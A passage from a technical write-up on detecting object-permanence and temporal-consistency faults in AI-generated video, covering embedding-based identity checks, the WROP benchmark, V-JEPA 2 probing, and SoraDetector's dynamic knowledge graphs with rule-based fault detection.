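A better identity check compares embeddings of the object from the two sides of the gap. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAM-Sim0.1*, did this for generated driving videos. They crop the object in up to 92 frames before it disappears and up to 92 after it returns, average the DINOv2 embeddings on each side, and compute the cosine similarity:

$$s = \cos(\bar e_{\text{before}}, \bar e_{\text{after}})$$

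Averaging across frames smooths out small changes of pose, but it can hide a fault such as a car that returns in the wrong colour and gradually regains the right one. Paudel and colleagues instead judge identity once per occlusion, comparing the last frame before it with the first frame after it, and use only frames in which the object is mostly in view. A tester can compute both measures and inspect any clip where their results conflict.

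Cui and colleagues count a return as a pass if $s$ is at least 0.803, the median for real clips. About half of real returns therefore fail, and a perfect generator would pass about 50% of the time. This threshold works for ranking generators but not for flagging faults. A fault detector should use a threshold that 95% of recorded returns pass, which for 40 recorded returns is the third-lowest similarity.

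Even a well-chosen similarity threshold can give wrong results. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) notes that the similarity drops when the same object returns with a different part showing, which would cause false alarms. Different objects that look alike are also hard to tell apart. In preliminary experiments for *The generator is the tracker* (2026), which tracks dancers in similar clothes, a bank of DINO features failed to match any returning dancer to the right identity.

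The mask around the returning object may also be wrong. *Learning to Reason with Persistent Object States for Video Instance Segmentation* (2026) measured how well two trackers' masks overlapped the correct ones after an object returned in recorded video. On one dataset, the overlap was 71% and 75% after absences of 5 to 10 frames, but 24% and 31% after more than 100. Only six absences were that long, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is still a good reason to check the mask before attributing a change in the object to the generator.

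### WROP

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, describe WROP, a benchmark from September 2026 that starts from the infant experiments. They wrote 150 scene generators, programs that each render many variations of one event with different colours, materials and lighting. The scenes fall into six families:

| Family | Scene generators | Example |
|---|---|---|
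| Moving object goes out of sight | 26 | Three balls roll through parallel tunnels |
| Screen covers still objects | 29 | A curtain closes over a stage and reopens |
| Object inside a container | 35 | Cups swap places with a ball under one |
| Barrier | 20 | A ball meets a hole too small for it |
| Lost support | 21 | A trapdoor opens under a ball |
| Collision | 19 | A cue ball breaks a rack |

The first three families test object permanence, and the others test solidity, the principle that solid objects do not pass through each other. Each clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and a prompt, and must generate the second half, which contains the key event. The exam has two clips from each scene generator, 300 in all.

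Zhang and colleagues chose human judges because they consider multimodal language models unreliable on exactly these abilities. Twenty raters watched pairs of anonymous continuations and chose the better one or called a tie. Zhang and colleagues turned the 361 judgments into Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses. A model rated $d$ points above another has an expected score of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

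with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 44 points, for example, means an expected score of 56%.

| Model | How it took the test | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Reference | 1724 | 1629–1865 |
| MiniMax H3 | Reference | 1724 | 1645–1838 |
| PWM-WROP | Continuation | 1680 | 1604–1782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Reference | 1650 | 1554–1752 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Editing | 1518 | 1425–1622 |
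| Wan-VACE 14B | Editing | 1507 | 1430–1591 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Editing | 1493 | 1404–1573 |
| Kling O3 Pro | Editing | 1471 | 1404–1534 |
| Grok Imagine | Continuation | 1457 | 1363–1555 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continuation | 1453 | 1364–1546 |
| Cosmos3 Super | Editing | 1409 | 1318–1489 |
| LTX-2.3 Dev | Editing | 1399 | 1298–1482 |
| HY-OmniWeaving | Editing | 1269 | 1159–1344 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continuation | 1248 | 1137–1316 |

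The intervals of the top four models all overlap, as do those of the eight below them. Each pair of models was compared only about four times, so the table can sort the models into rough groups but not an exact order. The ratings also cover more than object permanence, because raters judged it together with natural motion and agreement with the prompt, and two fifths of the scene generators test solidity.

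How a model was tested, shown in the second column, matters at least as much as which model it was. Continuation models carry on from the input clip. Reference models use it as a guide and regenerate the whole event. Editing models repaint the input clip frame by frame, so their output ends before the key event and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, can't show what happens afterwards. A low rating for one of the seven editing entries is therefore weak evidence about how well the generator handles hidden objects. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 was tested as an editing model, although Google also offers it for extending clips.

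### A fourth ball and the wrong cup

The failures Zhang and colleagues describe are more useful for finding faults than the ranking. In one scene, three coloured balls roll into parallel tunnels and should come out in the same lanes. In Gemini Omni Flash's output, there was a fourth ball and the balls were no longer in their lanes. The ORS would miss this because SAM 3 would find a ball in every frame, but counting the balls before and after the tunnels would reveal the extra one.

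In another scene, a ball sits under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable. The turntable rotates 180 degrees, which moves that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly, but then lifted the cup now at the front and showed the ball under it. Checks on the ball's identity and the number of balls would both pass. To find the fault, a program has to track the cups through the rotation and check whether the ball is still under the same one.

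Seedance 2.5 also failed a simpler scene, in which a screen should slide in front of three objects and away again. The objects stayed partly visible while the screen passed over an empty area beside them. When the screen moved away, all three objects suddenly appeared from the empty area. A tester who checks only the objects afterward could miss this error, but it becomes obvious if they also check that the screen covered the objects.

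### What fine-tuning achieved

Zhang and colleagues made PWM-WROP by fine-tuning Cosmos3-Nano, an open model from NVIDIA, on 1.5 million WROP clips. PWM-WROP came third overall and beat the next continuation model, Grok Imagine, by 222 points, although its output is only 320 by 192 pixels. It ranked first on tests where a screen covers still objects and third on the other two permanence families, but eighth on collisions.

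This is promising, but it doesn't show how much the training helped. The continuation models differ in architecture as well as training, and Zhang and colleagues say the gap can't be attributed to training alone. Comparing Cosmos3-Nano before and after fine-tuning would isolate the effect of training, but the ranking doesn't include the unmodified model. It does include the larger Cosmos3 Super, but as an editing model.

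The training clips also came from an earlier render of the same 150 scene generators as the test. PWM-WROP had therefore trained on every type of event in the test, while the other 13 models had not trained on WROP at all. The result shows that a model can learn these events, but scenes from outside the 150 generators would be needed to test whether it could also keep track of, for example, a dog behind a parked car.

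### What video predictors keep of a hidden object

All of these tests judge the finished video. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) instead examined the internal predictions of V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts embeddings rather than generating pictures. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into embeddings, and its predictor fills in embeddings for the hidden parts.

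For their October study, Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of clips that differ only inside a hidden region. In one the ball is still there, and in the other it has vanished. They gave the model the visible part and tested whether its prediction $\hat z$ for the hidden region was closer to the embedding of the first clip or the second:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

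If $e$ is positive, the prediction is closer to the clip with the ball. When the ball was moving, the middle-sized of the three versions tested predicted that it was there in 92% of 60 scenes at the moment it was hidden, and in none about 0.27 seconds later. When the ball was stationary, the average was 41% of scenes from about half a second onwards. Copying the last view of the stationary ball would have given 97% or more.

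After 0.27 seconds, $e$ was -0.030, compared with -0.094 for a ball that had never existed, so the prediction retained a trace of the ball. A simple classifier could tell from the encoder's embeddings whether a closed box contained the ball, with an accuracy of at least 91% for 3.5 seconds. But half a second after the box closed, the same kind of classifier detected the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

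The result depends on the set-up. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surrounding picture, as in the model's original training, the same version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The scenes were also simple drawings. Because V-JEPA 2 is not a diffusion generator, its failure does not explain why Seedance lifts the wrong cup. The closest parallel is Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an earlier NVIDIA model that generates video piece by piece. After about two seconds, it predicted a ball in a stationary box in 87% of scenes, but in a moving box in only 23%.

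After only 3,000 training steps on synthetic scenes with containers, V-JEPA 2's predictor always predicted that the ball would be in the box. Its score on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark of possible and impossible events, also rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. Predictors trained on scenes without containers scored between 87.8% and 91.9%, but they predicted the ball in the box in at most 18% of scenes. A higher benchmark score therefore does not prove object permanence.

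Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on clips of hands closing, some with a coin inside. It predicted a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin had been taken away before the hand closed. The sample was tiny, but a generator trained on scenes of object permanence could learn the same shortcut. A test therefore needs some clips in which the object should be absent.

*State World Models* (2026) gives a more general reason for using pairs. One correct ending doesn't show that a model is sensitive to what was hidden, because the ending may just be the most likely one. If the hidden object differs between two clips and the endings are identical, at least one ending is wrong.

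### Did the hiding cause the failure?

A generator that can't show a burning match properly in plain view will also fail when the match is hidden. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) separates this kind of failure from failures caused by the hiding itself. Its benchmark, STEVO-Bench, has 225 tasks in which a process starts and then a card, darkness or a camera turn hides it. An automatic check first discards clips in which the process never started or the hiding failed, and the process is judged only in the remaining clips.

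They also ran tasks with nothing hidden. On average across Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process continued correctly in 84.6% of clips when it stayed in view and in 17.4% when it was hidden for a while. An air mattress with an open valve, for example, stopped deflating when the light went off. Complete success, which also required plausible physics and a coherent scene, fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. Their main results give lower figures for hidden processes, 8.7% for Veo 3 and 8.1% for Sora 2 Pro.

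*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), which covers 23 models and 9,600 videos, found the same pattern with moving cameras: returning objects tended to resume in the state they were in when the camera left. A test that uses only unchanging objects, such as a mug on a table, would miss this problem because those objects should return in the same state.

### A protocol for a new generator

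Someone with access to a new generator can combine the best parts of these tests in eight steps:

1. *Write the scenes.* Twenty are enough to start, and they should include screens, camera turns and moving containers. Some should contain a process, such as a burning candle. Each scene needs four versions: the object stays in view, the object is hidden and returns, a different object is hidden and returns, and someone visibly removes the object before the hiding. With five clips of each version, that makes 400 clips.

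2. *Film the same events.* About 40 recorded returns, saved at the generator's resolution and compression, are enough to set a rough threshold for identity and show how often the tools fail on real objects.

3. *Confirm the hiding.* Set aside every clip in which the object never fully disappears, and report how many there were. In the rest, mark the last clear view before the gap and the first clear view after it. Take these times from the generated clip itself, not from a reference. If the cover never moves away, the result is "cannot tell".

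4. *Count.* Run a detector with the same phrase on both sides of the gap. A missing cup or a fourth ball is a fault, unless the scene explains it. In the version where someone removes the object, any return is a fault.

5. *Compare identity.* Compute the similarity between crops with similar views, and use the threshold from the recorded clips. A person should look at every clip below it and a sample of those above it.

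6. *Check the place.* Follow the cover or container through the gap, and check that the object comes back where its path or its container should have taken it. Identical cups need a person to follow them.

7. *Check the state.* Compare the returned object with its last clear view and with the version that stayed in view. The candle should be shorter, and the mug should not have changed.

8. *Report the steps separately.* Give the number of clips that fail at each one, and group the results by how long the object was hidden.

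Suppose 100 clips are meant to hide an object and then bring it back, but only 80 actually hide it, and 40 of those pass every check. The success rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 61%. If clips in which the object stays in view pass 90% of the time, hiding the object lowers the pass rate by about 40 percentage points. Counting the 20 clips that never hid the object as successes would raise the rate to 60% and give the generator credit for clips that didn't follow the prompt.

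The interval understates the uncertainty because five clips of the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. Even if the clips were independent, you would need about 390 usable clips from each generator to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one.

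## Building a dynamic knowledge graph of a video

Seedance 2.5 put the ball under the front cup when it should have been under the back one. The ball itself looked right and there was only one of it, so the error was in its relation to the cups. To find such an error, a program has to record how objects relate to each other as well as where each one is.

A *knowledge graph* records objects and their relations as triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (ball, under, cup 1). Each subject or object is a node, and each relation is an edge from subject to object. While a static knowledge graph describes a single frame, a *dynamic knowledge graph* covers the whole video. Its nodes are objects tracked from frame to frame, and its edges record how their relations change. Later papers often call much the same structure a *temporal scene graph*, a sequence of graphs, one per frame,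 in which each object keeps the same label.

Chu and colleagues built SoraDetector around a dynamic knowledge graph in May 2024. GPT-4 did nearly every step, and current models and trackers would do each one better. The procedure is still worth studying because the researchers published the full output for six Sora clips, including the intermediate graphs, so a reader can see which step introduced each error.

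### Choosing the frames

SoraDetector first keeps one frame in five, so a fault that lasts two frames has a 40% chance of appearing in the sample. A neural network turns each sampled frame into an embedding, and the program picks keyframes by density-peak clustering.

The method gives each frame two numbers. The local density $\rho_i$ measures how many other frames look like frame $i$:

$$\rho_i = \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(d_{ij}/d_c)^2}$$

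Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings and $d_c$ is a cutoff distance. A simpler version just counts the frames closer than $d_c$. The relative distance $\delta_i$ is the distance from frame $i$ to the nearest frame with a higher density. The densest frame has no such neighbour, so it gets its distance to the farthest frame instead. The frames with the largest product

$$\gamma_i = \rho_i \, \delta_i$$

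become keyframes. A high product means that a frame is typical of its surroundings and far from any frame that is more typical.

Suppose each embedding is a single number and a clip has seven sampled frames. In the first three a glass stands upright, in the last three it lies on its side, and in frame 4 it has briefly become two glasses. With the counting version and a cutoff of 1.5:

| Frame | Embedding | Density $\rho$ | Distance $\delta$ | Product $\gamma$ |
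|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (two glasses) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Frames 2 and 6 become the keyframes, and they summarize the clip well. But the only faulty frame gets the lowest product, because no other frame looks like it. The smoother formula raises its product only to about 0.1, which is still the lowest. A method that selects typical frames tends to leave out brief faults.

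SoraDetector therefore adds *detail frames* around the keyframes. It compares each keyframe with the next one, treating the first and last frames of the clip as keyframes. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it goes through the frames between them and keeps each one that differs by more than the threshold from the last frame it kept. Otherwise, it skips all the frames between them. This is a serious weakness for fault detection, because it can miss a cup that vanishes for a second and comes back between two similar keyframes.

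Each keyframe and its detail frames form a cluster. For the eight-second clip that Chu and colleagues call "Liquid Pouring", the program selected three keyframes and six detail frames. It kept no frames between 1.33 and 3.68 seconds, or between 5.66 and 7.19 seconds.

### From triples to a score

GPT-4 then lists the objects in each frame and writes triples for their relations, which gives one static graph per frame. Chu and colleagues see it as an advantage that the model can describe more than position. If a person holds a book, for example, it can write (person, reading, book). This is also a risk when looking for faults, because "reading" is a guess at a plausible explanation of the picture, and a model that guesses this way can miss implausible content. Lazarev and colleagues warn of the same problem in robot videos, where a language model may record the outcome the task called for instead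 of the one shown in the frames.

In the paper's method, the program tracks the objects through a cluster, compares each pair of consecutive frames for changes in the objects' relations, and builds a dynamic graph with the tracked objects as nodes and the changes as edges. It does this for each cluster to find brief faults, and once across all the keyframes to find faults such as clothes that change colour between scenes.

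Finally, GPT-4 receives the frames, the dynamic graph and a summary of the video. For each type of implausible change it gives a severity from 0 (no fault) to 10, with a written reason. It also scores faults within single frames and the mismatch between the video and its prompt. The overall score is

$$100 - 2H_c - 4\sum_i T_i \sum_j s_{ij} - 4\sum_i T_i \sum_j d_{ij}$$

where $H_c$ is the severity of the mismatch with the prompt, $s_{ij}$ are the severities of the single-frame faults at keyframe $i$, $d_{ij}$ are those of the faults over time in its cluster, and $T_i$ is the share of the video that the keyframe stands for. A higher score means a better video.

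A video with $m$ keyframes takes $4m+2$ calls to GPT-4. At an average of $0.08 per call, a typical video with three or four keyframes cost $1.28. The published output accounts for all of these calls. Each keyframe takes four, one each to build its static graph, describe the changes in its cluster, look for faults in the frame and look for faults over time. The other two write the summary and compare it with the prompt. That leaves no call to build a graph across all keyframes, and none of the six reports contains such a graph.

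### A worked report: "Liquid Pouring"

The prompt for this clip was "Pouring red liquid onto the table." SoraDetector's report gives these triples for the three keyframes:

| Time | Triples |
|---|---|
| 3.68 s | (ice cube, inside, glass); (red liquid, inside, glass) |
| 5.51 s | (glass, pouring, red liquid); (spilled red liquid, on, table); (glass, contains, ice cube); (glass, contains, red liquid) |
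| 7.73 s | (ice cube, inside, glass); (red liquid, under, glass) |

Next come the changes in each cluster:

- *First cluster:* the glass, ice cube and liquid are all "unchanged".
- *Second cluster:* the glass "changed tilt progressively", the liquid "spilled progressively" and the spill "increased area progressively". The ice cube and the table are unchanged.
- *Third cluster:* the glass goes "from the air to the table". The ice cube and the liquid are unchanged.

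From all this, GPT-4 reported three faults over time:

| Time | Fault | Type | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00–5.66 s | The glass goes from lying to standing with no outside force | Implausible motion | 9 |
| 5.00–5.66 s | The liquid comes out of the bottom of the glass | Implausible penetration | 8 |
| 7.19–7.94 s | The glass falls from the air to the table with no outside force | Implausible motion | 7 |

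It scored the mismatch with the prompt at 7, and found two slight flaws in the ice at the first keyframe, with severities of 1 and 2. After weighting by time, the single-frame faults come to 1.73 and the faults over time to 5.87, so the overall score is

$$100 - 2 \times 7 - 4 \times 1.73 - 4 \times 5.87 = 55.6$$

The three faults plausibly describe a clip in which a glass behaves very strangely, but the graphs contributed little to finding them. Two are about what holds the glass up, and none of the static graphs has an edge between the glass and the table. The third depends on where the liquid leaves the glass, and the triple (glass, pouring, red liquid) would be the same whether the liquid flowed over the rim or through the base. GPT-4 must have found these faults mostly from the frames.

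The report also contradicts itself. The summary describes a glass that starts upright and ends on its side, but the worst fault is a glass that goes from lying to standing. The reason given for the last fault is also wrong, since a glass in the air needs no outside force to fall. The fault is that nothing was holding it up. The time spans are the first and last frames of each cluster, so they give the frames that GPT-4 received, not the moments when the faults began and ended.

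Another problem is that Chu and colleagues don't print the weights $T_i$. Each keyframe seems to be weighted by the length of the stretch from halfway to the previous keyframe to halfway to the next, since weights calculated this way reproduce the totals in their other reports to within rounding. For "Liquid Pouring", the weights would be 0.57, 0.25 and 0.17. The total for faults over time would then be about 5.5 instead of 5.87, which would raise the overall score to about 57.

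The weights matter more than the small discrepancy, because they make a fault's effect on the score depend on its cluster. The fault with a severity of 9 lowered the score by about 9 points in the second cluster, but would have lowered it by 21 in the first. A clip of a man on a treadmill has one temporal fault, with a severity of 8, but because the clip has only one keyframe, the fault takes off 32 points and leaves a score of 58. The published score is 56 because of an arithmetic slip. Two clips with similar scores can therefore have very different numbers of faults. The score also includes how well a clip matches its prompt, which accounts for 14 of the 44.4 points that "Liquid Pouring" lost. The list of faults is therefore a better guide to temporal inconsistency than the total score.

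### The basketball clip, read by hand

The graphs for another Sora clip do contain a fault that a reader can find without seeing a single frame. These are all the balls in them, with their names as GPT-4 wrote them:

| Time | Balls | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 s | basketball_1 | approaching the hoop |
| 5.28 s | basketball | inside the net |
| 6.40 s | Basketball_1, Basketball_2 | one approaching the hoop, one inside it |
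| 7.84 s | basketball | entering the net |

The number of balls in successive graphs is one, one, two and one. A second ball appears between 5.28 and 6.40 seconds, and the graphs don't show where it came from. Judging by position, the ball in the net at 5.28 seconds is probably the one inside the hoop at 6.40, so the approaching ball is probably the new one.

A program that matched nodes by name would get this wrong, reporting four balls vanishing and four appearing over the whole clip. If it ignored capitalization and looked back more than one keyframe, it would make a worse error, linking the new ball to the original basketball_1 because they share a name.

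GPT-4 reported the sudden appearance of a ball, with a severity of 8. But its list of changes for that cluster describes one ball as "consistently approaching" and the other as "unchanged inside" the hoop, and doesn't include a ball appearing. GPT-4 didn't report the disappearance by 7.84 seconds. That disappearance may not be a fault, because a ball that has gone through the hoop has 1.4 seconds to fall out of the picture.

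The largest deductions were for the ball catching fire. GPT-4 listed the fire under two fault types, with severities of 10 and 8, which together took 24 points off the score. The prompt was "Basketball through hoop then explodes," so an annotator who excuses changes that a prompt asks for would probably excuse the fire, and the score would rise from 55 to 79. Chu and colleagues had ruled out prompts that conflict with real-world physics for this reason, but they missed this one.

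### Turning change lists into edges

In SoraDetector's reports, the dynamic graph is a list with a phrase for each object, such as "slight movement" or "spilled progressively", although the paper defines it more strictly, with edges between tracked objects. The edges matter because a program can use them to detect that (ball, under, cup 1) became (ball, under, cup 2) while nobody lifted either cup, whereas it can't compare "slight movement" with anything.

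*Action Scene Graphs for Long-Form Understanding of Egocentric Videos* (Rodin, Furnari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines such a graph for footage from wearable cameras. The graph is $G(t) = (V(t), E(t))$, where the nodes $V$ and edges $E$ depend on time. Every edge has a relation from a fixed set, and a node with the index $i$ is the same physical object at every moment. The researchers first had people label each moment separately, so one plate could have different indices at different times. They then went through the whole clip and gave each object a single index. SoraDetector's reports lack that last step, which would have settled how many basketballs there were.

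Software can now do most of the graph building. In *Exploiting Long-Term Dependencies for Generating Dynamic Scene Graphs*, Feng, Mostafa and colleagues (2021) matched the objects in each frame to existing tracks. They scored each possible pair by adding up the differences in category and appearance and the distance between the boxes, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the lowest total score. The algorithm pairs objects even when they don't belong together, so if a table leaves the picture as a sofa enters, it will match the sofa to the table's track. Feng and colleagues therefore rejected any pair that differed too much in both category and appearance, and started a new track for the object.

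Once the objects have fixed labels, a simple update can maintain the relations. In the pipeline that Lazarev and colleagues built, a model reports only which relations start and stop, and the program keeps the rest:

$$R_t = (R_{t-1} \setminus \Delta_t^-) \cup \Delta_t^+$$

Here $R_t$ is the set of relations at frame $t$, $\Delta_t^-$ contains the relations that ended and $\Delta_t^+$ those that began. The pipeline stores actions such as grasping, pouring or releasing separately, each with a start and an end. In "Liquid Pouring", this update would have added (glass, pouring, liquid) and (liquid, on, table) at the second keyframe and kept (ice cube, inside, glass) from the first. It would not have added "contains" as a new relation, because the pipeline uses a fixed list of relations and "contains" is the inverse of "inside".

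Most of SoraDetector's other components have a replacement too:

| Step | SoraDetector, 2024 | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | One in five, then keyframes and detail frames | Tracking in every frame, with relations from about 30 sampled frames |
| Objects | GPT-4 lists them again for each keyframe | A current multimodal model names them once, and SAM 3 finds them |
| Identity | Names that GPT-4 chooses | SAM 3 tracks with fixed labels, and SAM 2.1 for gaps |
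| Relations | Free wording | A fixed list that includes support, containment, holding and touching |
| Changes | A phrase for each object | Relations that start and stop, and actions with times |
| Checking | None between steps | A second pass compares each relation with the frames and masks |

Lazarev and colleagues used the open model Qwen3.8-27B for the language-model steps, and the whole pipeline took about 94 seconds per video. It records only the robot, the object it handles, and the surfaces or containers that the object leaves and reaches, so it would need to record more before it could look for faults in general. For example, it would leave out most of the guests in the birthday clip from Chu and colleagues' set.

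Stored relations also make it easier to state when something happened. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attaches a start and end time in seconds to each relation, as in (cup, on, table, 0 to 3.2). A program can then look for a relation that ends and is not replaced by another, as when a cup is no longer on the table, in a hand or anywhere else.

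### Rules for finding faults

When the graph has fixed labels and typed edges, a program can search it for a pattern that matches each fault type except texture jitter. The patterns below follow the seven fault types used earlier for labelling.

| Fault type | Pattern in the graph | Ordinary event with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance or disappearance | A node starts or ends away from the picture's edge, with nothing covering or containing it | The detector missed a small or blurred object |
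| Change of identity | A node keeps its track but its colour, face or category changes, with no action to explain it | The object turned, or the light changed |
| Shape distortion | The number or proportions of a node's parts change | The object turned towards the camera |
| Merging or splitting | The number of nodes of one kind changes while two of them touch | One person stepped behind another |
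| Penetration | "Outside" becomes "inside" with no opening on the path | The object passed in front, not through |
| Wrong or missing interaction | A relation changes with no action, or an action changes nothing | The action happened between sampled frames |
| Texture jitter | None | None |

A graph of objects and relations has nowhere to record the weave of a jacket, so texture jitter still needs the pixel measures.

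The disappearance rule needs exceptions for objects that leave the picture or go behind something else. *World Consistency Score* (2025) includes both in its definition of object permanence, but the simple formula it suggests leaves them out. The formula takes the fraction of frames in which each object remains present after it first appears, so a car that drives out of the picture halfway through would score 50%, the same as a car that vanishes at that point.

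Containers need a separate rule that whatever goes into a closed container stays there and moves with it until the container opens. This rule would catch the ball under the wrong cup, since the ball's edge should still lead to the same cup after the turntable rotates. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) describes several faults that break the rule. A basket comes down over a ball and lifts to reveal an empty table, a cloth covering an object falls flat though the object had no way out, and someone removes a small cloth to reveal an object too big to have fit under it. Detecting the last fault also requires the sizes of the objects, which a triple such as (object, under, cloth) doesn't contain.

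The simplest rule is to count objects across keyframes, and it finds a change in SoraDetector's own graphs that SoraDetector missed. In a clip of archaeologists digging up a plastic chair, the graphs for the five keyframes contain one chair, then two, two, one and one. SoraDetector's report lists the chair's fluid appearance and floating as problems, but it doesn't mention a second chair. Either a second chair appears for a while or GPT-4 detected one that wasn't there, and checking the frames at 5.33 and 6.83 seconds would show which. The count also changes in the wolf pup clip, where GPT-4 labeled the pups as foxes and counted three, three and two.

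Some researchers write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences. The disappearance rule might read

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{visible}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\text{visible}(x) \lor \text{hidden}(x) \lor \text{left}(x))\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every frame" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next frame". *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (2024) argues that ordinary if-else checks become impractical as prompts get longer. That is a good argument for checking whether a video follows a complicated prompt. A list of fault rules doesn't grow with the prompt, so if-else checks are probably enough for it.

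A follow-up, *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025), uses a multimodal model to turn the video into an automaton, a formal model of its sequence of states, and calculates the probability that the automaton satisfies a rule. This is better than forcing a yes or no at every frame, but rules that must hold at every frame are hard to satisfy. If the multimodal model is 95% sure that a cup is visible in each of 20 frames, and the frames are treated as independent, the probability that it is visible in all of them is only 36%.

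### Where the rules misfire

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of such rules on generated video. It applies three of them to the object that a robot handles. *Duplication* is two separate masks of similar size that both match the object in one frame. *Pop-in* is a new track that starts somewhere else while the original is still visible. *Vanishing* is a stable track that ends inside the picture before the video ends, with no other track to continue it. The rule with the strongest signal determines the video's tracking score. Gemini 4 Argon also sees 16 frames and estimates the probability that something appears from nowhere or duplicates. The final score is the average of this estimate and the tracking score.

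Combining the rules with Gemini raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.957 on 880 videos. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen video with the fault gets a higher score than one without it. The gain is mostly in detecting extra objects, because an object vanished in only 4 of the 163 faulty videos that Yang and colleagues reviewed.

In the same test, the method also raised false alarms. At the threshold that best separated the labelled videos, it flagged 12.3% of real recordings, in which no object can duplicate or vanish. Gemini alone flagged 0.8%. The check for penetration did worse on some generators. It flagged 29.7% of the videos from NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano, while people found penetration in 10.5%, so at least 64% of those flags were wrong.

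A graph that leaves things out can cause false alarms. For the birthday clip, SoraDetector's first static graph contains a cake and 22 candles but no people. The second contains the grandmother, a group of guests and 11 candles. Applying the rules to these graphs would flag the grandmother as appearing from nowhere and half the candles as vanishing. The clip's summary places the grandmother in the first keyframe, so the first graph was wrong about her, and probably about the candles.

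Newer extractors also omit a lot. Kim and colleagues found that 98.9% of the objects in their graphs were in the video, but the graphs covered only 43.6% of the objects and 11.5% of the actions that were both in the prompt and in the video. An object's presence in such a graph is therefore good evidence that it was in the video, but its absence is almost no evidence that it wasn't. Missing actions matter even more for the interaction rule. If someone picks up a mug and the graph doesn't record the action, the mug seems to have left the table by itself.

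Relations have the same weakness. On 100 labelled robot videos, 94% of the relations that Lazarev and colleagues extracted were correct, but they found only 74% of the relations present. If a program extracted relations separately from each frame with that recall, and its misses were independent, it would miss an unchanged relation in the next frame 26% of the time. This is a good reason to keep each relation until something ends it, as Lazarev and colleagues do in their update.

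*SceneGraphVLM* (2026) gives a model the previous frame's graph as context for the next frame. It finds the task much harder when that graph is the model's own output, because mistakes about objects and relations can carry forward. A false edge at the start may then look like a consistent fact for the rest of the clip.

Smoothing labels over time, like filling gaps in a track, can hide a real fault. In an example from Feng and colleagues, fast movement and occlusion make a broom unrecognisable in three frames. Their system labels it correctly using clear views from over four seconds earlier, and they designed the system to avoid sudden appearances and disappearances. This correction is right for a recording, but in a generated clip where the broom really turns into a stick, it could keep the label "broom" and hide the change. A fault detector should store each frame's original label next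 to the corrected one, and treat a lasting disagreement between them as a candidate fault.

Inconsistent wording also causes false alarms. In the basketball clip, one graph has (backboard, attached to, hoop) and a later one has (hoop, mounted on, backboard). A rule that looks for reversed relations would flag this, though both triples describe the same attachment. Software can catch many such errors before applying any rules by merging synonyms and inverse relations and by checking that every edge connects two nodes on the object list. The first graph of the chair clip fails the second check because its shovels are "used by" person_1 and person_2, who aren't on the list.

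A second identity check helps only if the program combines it with the first in a way that suits the tool. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) counts an object as persisting only if SAM 2 still tracks it and a multimodal model still recognises it. In some of its examples, the tracker followed a shapeless blob that the model correctly rejected. Flagging an object when either check fails finds more faults than using one check alone, but it also raises more false alarms. With the failure rates from the earlier example of two trackers (4% and 5%), it would flag 8.8% of intact objects. Requiring both checks to fail keeps false alarms rare, as in that example, but would miss the blob. Flagging on either failure suits a tool that sends candidates to a person, while requiring both suits a tool that rejects clips by itself.

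The evidence behind an alarm also needs checking. Yang and colleagues do this with a separate model that is given the masks but not the scores. It can have the program redo a mask, but it can't change a verdict. For their rule that an object should move only after the robot touches it, the model repaired the masks in 52 videos, and the AUROC on those videos rose from 0.791 to 0.923. The rule stayed the same, but the original masks had covered the wrong things.

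## How well graph-based detection works

When Chu and colleagues tested SoraDetector on faults over time, its F1 was 46.16 with its graphs and 3.31 without them. Several details of the test weaken that result, and later studies have found much smaller gains.

Chu and colleagues' test set has 50 clips, each at least eight seconds long, from Runway's video generator Gen-2. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to provoke many kinds of fault. Human annotators found faults in 46 of the 50 clips, with an average of 1.94 faults across frames and 1.08 single-frame faults per clip.

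| Version | F1, faults over time | F1, single-frame faults | Right about whether a clip has a fault over time | Right about whether a clip has any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SoraDetector | 46.16 | 43.15 | 64% | 98% |
| No single-frame graphs | 45.78 | 19.79 | 64% | 94% |
| No dynamic graph | 5.97 | 42.05 | 40% | 88% |
| No graphs | 3.31 | 18.69 | 36% | 68% |

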